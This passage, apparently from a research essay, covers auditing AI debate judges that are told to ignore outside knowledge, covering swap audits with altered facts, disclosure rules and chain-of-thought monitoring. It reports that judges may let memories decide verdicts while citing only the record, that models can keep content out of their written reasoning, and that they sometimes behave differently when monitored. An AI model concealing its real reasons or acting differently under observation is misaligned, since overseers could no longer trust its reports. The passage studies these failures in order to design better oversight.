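Without the invented names, the auditor would have attributed all 50 verdicts that went against the record to memory. About 14 of them probably reflect ordinary unreliability, which can be considerable in AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, and the small Qwen3 4B did so on 44.4%.

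The altered facts should be plausible, because Lee and colleagues' judges resisted absurd references much more strongly than believable ones. An auditor who used absurd facts would overstate how often memory decides normal debates. The altered document should also look like the documents the judge usually sees, or a capable judge may detect the test.

The audit measures whether a judge obeys the instruction to ignore what it knows, not whether its verdicts are accurate, so a judge that follows a false document passes. If the judge's memory is more reliable than the documents debaters supply in practice, a perfect score is a reason to reconsider the ban on using outside knowledge.

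### Reasons that cite only the record

A judge can also decide a case on outside knowledge and then give reasons that come entirely from the record. Suppose the judge in the thread-safety dispute remembers the warning and has instructions to ignore it. It rules against Alice, explaining that she gave no documentation for her claim that the function is thread-safe. Anyone can confirm this from the transcript. But the judge accepted three other claims that Alice made without documentation, and it doubted this one because of what it remembered.

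This can happen without the judge deceiving anyone. It may have found the claim unconvincing without any record of why. An auditor who reads only the explanation will find nothing wrong with it.

The swap audit can estimate how often memory decides a verdict without the judge mentioning an outside fact. Suppose the judge mentioned an outside fact in only nine of the 50 verdicts against the record. If memory caused about 36 of those 50 verdicts, roughly 27 of the 36 contain no such mention.

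*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports cases where AI judges' verdicts didn't match their written analysis. The judges listed the evidence for and against a factual claim before ruling on it. When the evidence conflicted, they sometimes ruled for one side. GPT-5.6 Terra did so 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided rulings. Evidently, listing the evidence carefully doesn't guarantee that the verdict will depend on it, though the cause here may have been a preference for clear verdicts rather than the use of outside knowledge.

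Besides the explanation, developers can read the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over this working, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

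The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same trend in its pre-release tests of models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

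According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most. Recalling one warning about a software library takes far less reasoning than even the six-minute problems, so a judge could use such a memory without writing it down, even if it needed written working for harder tasks. The judge's chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how it followed a long derivation than of which facts it remembered.

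AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. A judge's reasoning about one debate may be much shorter than that. The finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI's report has no figures on how often models leave content out this way in normal use. But a ban on outside knowledge is close to such an instruction. A judge told not to introduce outside facts may keep them out of its reasoning while still letting them influence its verdict.

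Monitors can also examine a model's actions or its internal activity. A judge's only important action is its verdict, which the swap audit tests. But 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. This weakens the audit, so auditors should mix altered debates in with real ones.

### A ban compared with a duty to disclose

If a judge is banned from using outside knowledge, it clearly breaks the rule by writing "I recall a warning about this function", but it appears to comply if it acts on the same memory without mentioning it. This matters most if the developer trains the judge to comply and measures compliance by reading its reasons, because training would then reward hiding the memory as much as ignoring it.

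A disclosure requirement removes that incentive, because the rule requires the judge to mention the memory. But the requirement still depends on the judge noticing what influenced it. A judge that finds Alice's claim unconvincing but can't identify why will have nothing to report under either rule.

The swap audit can compare the two rules on the same debates. For each rule, the auditor would count the verdicts that changed because of memory and how many of those the judge had flagged. If disclosure produced more memory-driven verdicts than a ban but the judge flagged nearly all of them, the debaters could correct many of the errors. The memory-driven verdicts that remained under a ban would be fewer but harder to find.

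A developer can also combine the two by forbidding the judge to base its verdict on remembered facts but requiring it to report any conflict between its memory and the record. In training, the report could go only to the developer, so that the debaters don't learn what the judge believes. The developer would still know which verdicts to treat with caution, but would be relying on the judge not to let a memory it has just reported affect its verdict.

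A developer could use two copies of the judge instead of relying on one to ignore what it knows. The first would see the real names and list whatever it remembered, and the debaters would respond with documents. The second would decide the case from a record with the names replaced and with any remembered facts that the documents had confirmed. Before trusting this arrangement, the developer should check that another copy can only rarely name the library from the disguised record.
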